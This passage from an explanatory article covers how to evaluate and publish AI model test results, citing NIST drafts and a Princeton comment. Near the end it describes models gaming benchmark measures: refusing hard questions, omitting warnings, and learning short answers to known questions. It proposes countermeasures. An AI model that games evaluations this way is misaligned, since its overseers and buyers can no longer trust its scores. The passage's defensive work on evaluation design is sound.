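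Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports tests of 14 models for such differences, with each task repeated five times. The tests measured consistency, robustness to changes in wording and conditions, how well a model predicted its own failures, and how serious those failures were. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. These findings come from a limited set of benchmarks, and the comment describes them as preliminary. The insurer could make a similar check by asking each model the same 100 questions five times and counting how many it answered correctly every time.

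### Publishing the results

Official guidance increasingly recommends this kind of detail, though it is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated testing of language models, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, it recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add scores for each dimension of reliability, the variation between runs, and the severity of failures.

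In August, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that want to design their own assessment. It combines several "events", each of which produces data on something the organisation wants to know about. This suits the insurer, which can't answer its question from any public leaderboard. The publisher of a leaderboard for many kinds of buyer can't design it around one organisation's goals, but can release the individual results so that each buyer can recalculate the ranking.

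Publishing several measures gives developers more opportunities to quote selectively. P's developer could truthfully advertise the most popular model, Q's the most accurate, and R's the most concise. A publisher can reduce the problem by fixing the dimensions in advance, always displaying a model's complete row, and asking developers who quote one result to link to the rest. These steps won't stop misleading advertisements, but they will make them easy to check. A single score doesn't prevent selective quotation either, since a developer can choose which leaderboard to mention.

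Developers can also train for each new measure. A model can avoid unsupported claims by refusing difficult questions, and shorten its answers by leaving out warnings. Bias substitution makes this likely when developers correct for one measure at a time. The publisher should therefore pair measures that are hard to game together. Refusing questions lowers the number of correct answers, and leaving out warnings should lower correctness if the answer key requires those warnings.

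Paired measures work less well when the developer knows the questions, because a model can learn short, correct answers to all of them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes how NIST is trying to prevent this by testing models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. The insurer can do the same on a smaller scale by writing new questions each year and having staff read a sample of the answers, including some that received full marks.
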